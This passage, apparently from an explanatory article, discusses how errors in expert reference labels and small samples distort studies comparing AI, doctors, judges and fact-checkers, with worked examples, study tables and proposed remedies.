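By the same standard, the Wisconsin data could reliably detect only a change in errors of about 10 points. Detecting a change of 2 points would take about 27 times as many cases, or 51,000. Laboratory studies can use fewer cases because they can test two policies on the same ones, and only the cases where the policies disagree affect the comparison. A court can't have a judge decide the same real case both with and without advice.

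### When experts decide what is right

In medicine and fact-checking, the reference answer is often a panel's opinion. Suppose a panel mislabels 10 of 100 scans in a yes-or-no task. A doctor makes 12 mistakes, 6 of them on scans the panel also got wrong, because she has the same training as the panel. An AI makes 4 mistakes, none on the scans the panel got wrong. Scored against the panel's labels, the doctor gets 90 scans right and the AI gets 86, although the doctor actually got 88 right and the AI 96.

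| | Actually right | Agrees with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 88 | 90 |
| AI | 96 | 86 |

A researcher who used the panel's labels would conclude that the doctor is better than the AI. If the doctor then adopted all the AI's answers, she would make eight fewer mistakes, but her measured accuracy would fall from 90 to 86 percent. The researcher would report that the doctor had over-relied on the AI.

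Label errors also cap measured accuracy. In the example, a perfect decision-maker would score 90 percent, and anyone who scored higher would have to repeat some of the panel's mistakes. *TamilEOT* (2026), on software that detects when a speaker has finished talking, estimates that its labels are 97.1 percent correct. Its best model scores 86.1 percent, so label errors don't yet matter much there. They matter most when an AI is better than the panel, because the panel is then wrong in most of the cases counted as the AI's mistakes. The AI in the example is right in 10 of its 14 disagreements with the panel.

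In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI on news reporting, a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60 percent of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. Counting all these disagreements as AI errors would therefore be unfair, though ambiguity doesn't prove the AI judge right. The review didn't cover claims that the AI judge had called true and experts had called false.

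Labels can also favor an AI trained on them, since it may repeat their errors. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of labels matters. They had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI trained on labels from the same public collection. The researchers then scored the answers against the collection's labels and against labels from a new panel of one radiologist and two trainees.

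| Labels used for scoring | Students alone | Students with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels, 50 images | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| New panel, 27 clear images | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

The new panel judged the other 23 images too uncertain to call. Students seemed to rely on the AI too much or too little depending on how the researchers treated these images.

The study shows that conclusions can depend on the labels, but it doesn't show that the AI's benefit was unreal. The AI raised the odds of a right answer by 23 percent when answers were scored against the public labels and by 16 percent when they were scored against the panel's, though the second estimate uses only about half the images. The panel is also a weak standard, because its members' initial yes-or-no ratings scored only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

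*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) recommends reporting results separately by how strongly the experts agree, because uncertain labels lower the scores of both people and AI. This is sensible, but the cases experts agree on also tend to be easy or to mostly have the same answer. Of the 27 clear knee images, 21 showed arthritis, so a student who always answered "arthritis" would have scored 78 percent.

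### What each remedy gives up

Waiting for a biopsy or a later arrest avoids relying on a panel, but it takes time. Dane County stopped assigning cases in 2019, but the article did not appear until 2025. The recorded outcome may also differ from the one that matters, a problem that *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) examines together with selective labels. A new arrest, for example, depends on what police notice as well as what the defendant does.

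Bringing in new experts to settle disputed cases is faster. But if they review only cases where the AI and the panel disagree, they will miss mistakes that both made, and the AI's wrong answers will still be scored as correct. They should also review a random sample of the cases where the two agreed, without knowing who gave which answer. To check whether a result depends on one person's opinion, researchers can recalculate it with each expert left out in turn, as *CleanPatrick* (2025) does for three experts who often disagreed about errors in image labels.

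Bounds require the fewest assumptions but may be too wide to guide a decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree to help fill in the missing outcomes. For example, if nearly every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, researchers could assume that detention is right. This gives a more definite answer than bounds do, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the judges make.

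Researchers can also have raters score the reasoning behind a decision, which works even when the outcome can't be observed, as with a defendant whom the judge detained. But this again makes expert opinion the standard, so raters may mark down a sound argument based on a pattern they don't know. A hospital could test its raters on patients who later had biopsies, by checking whether decisions were right more often when raters scored the reasoning highly.
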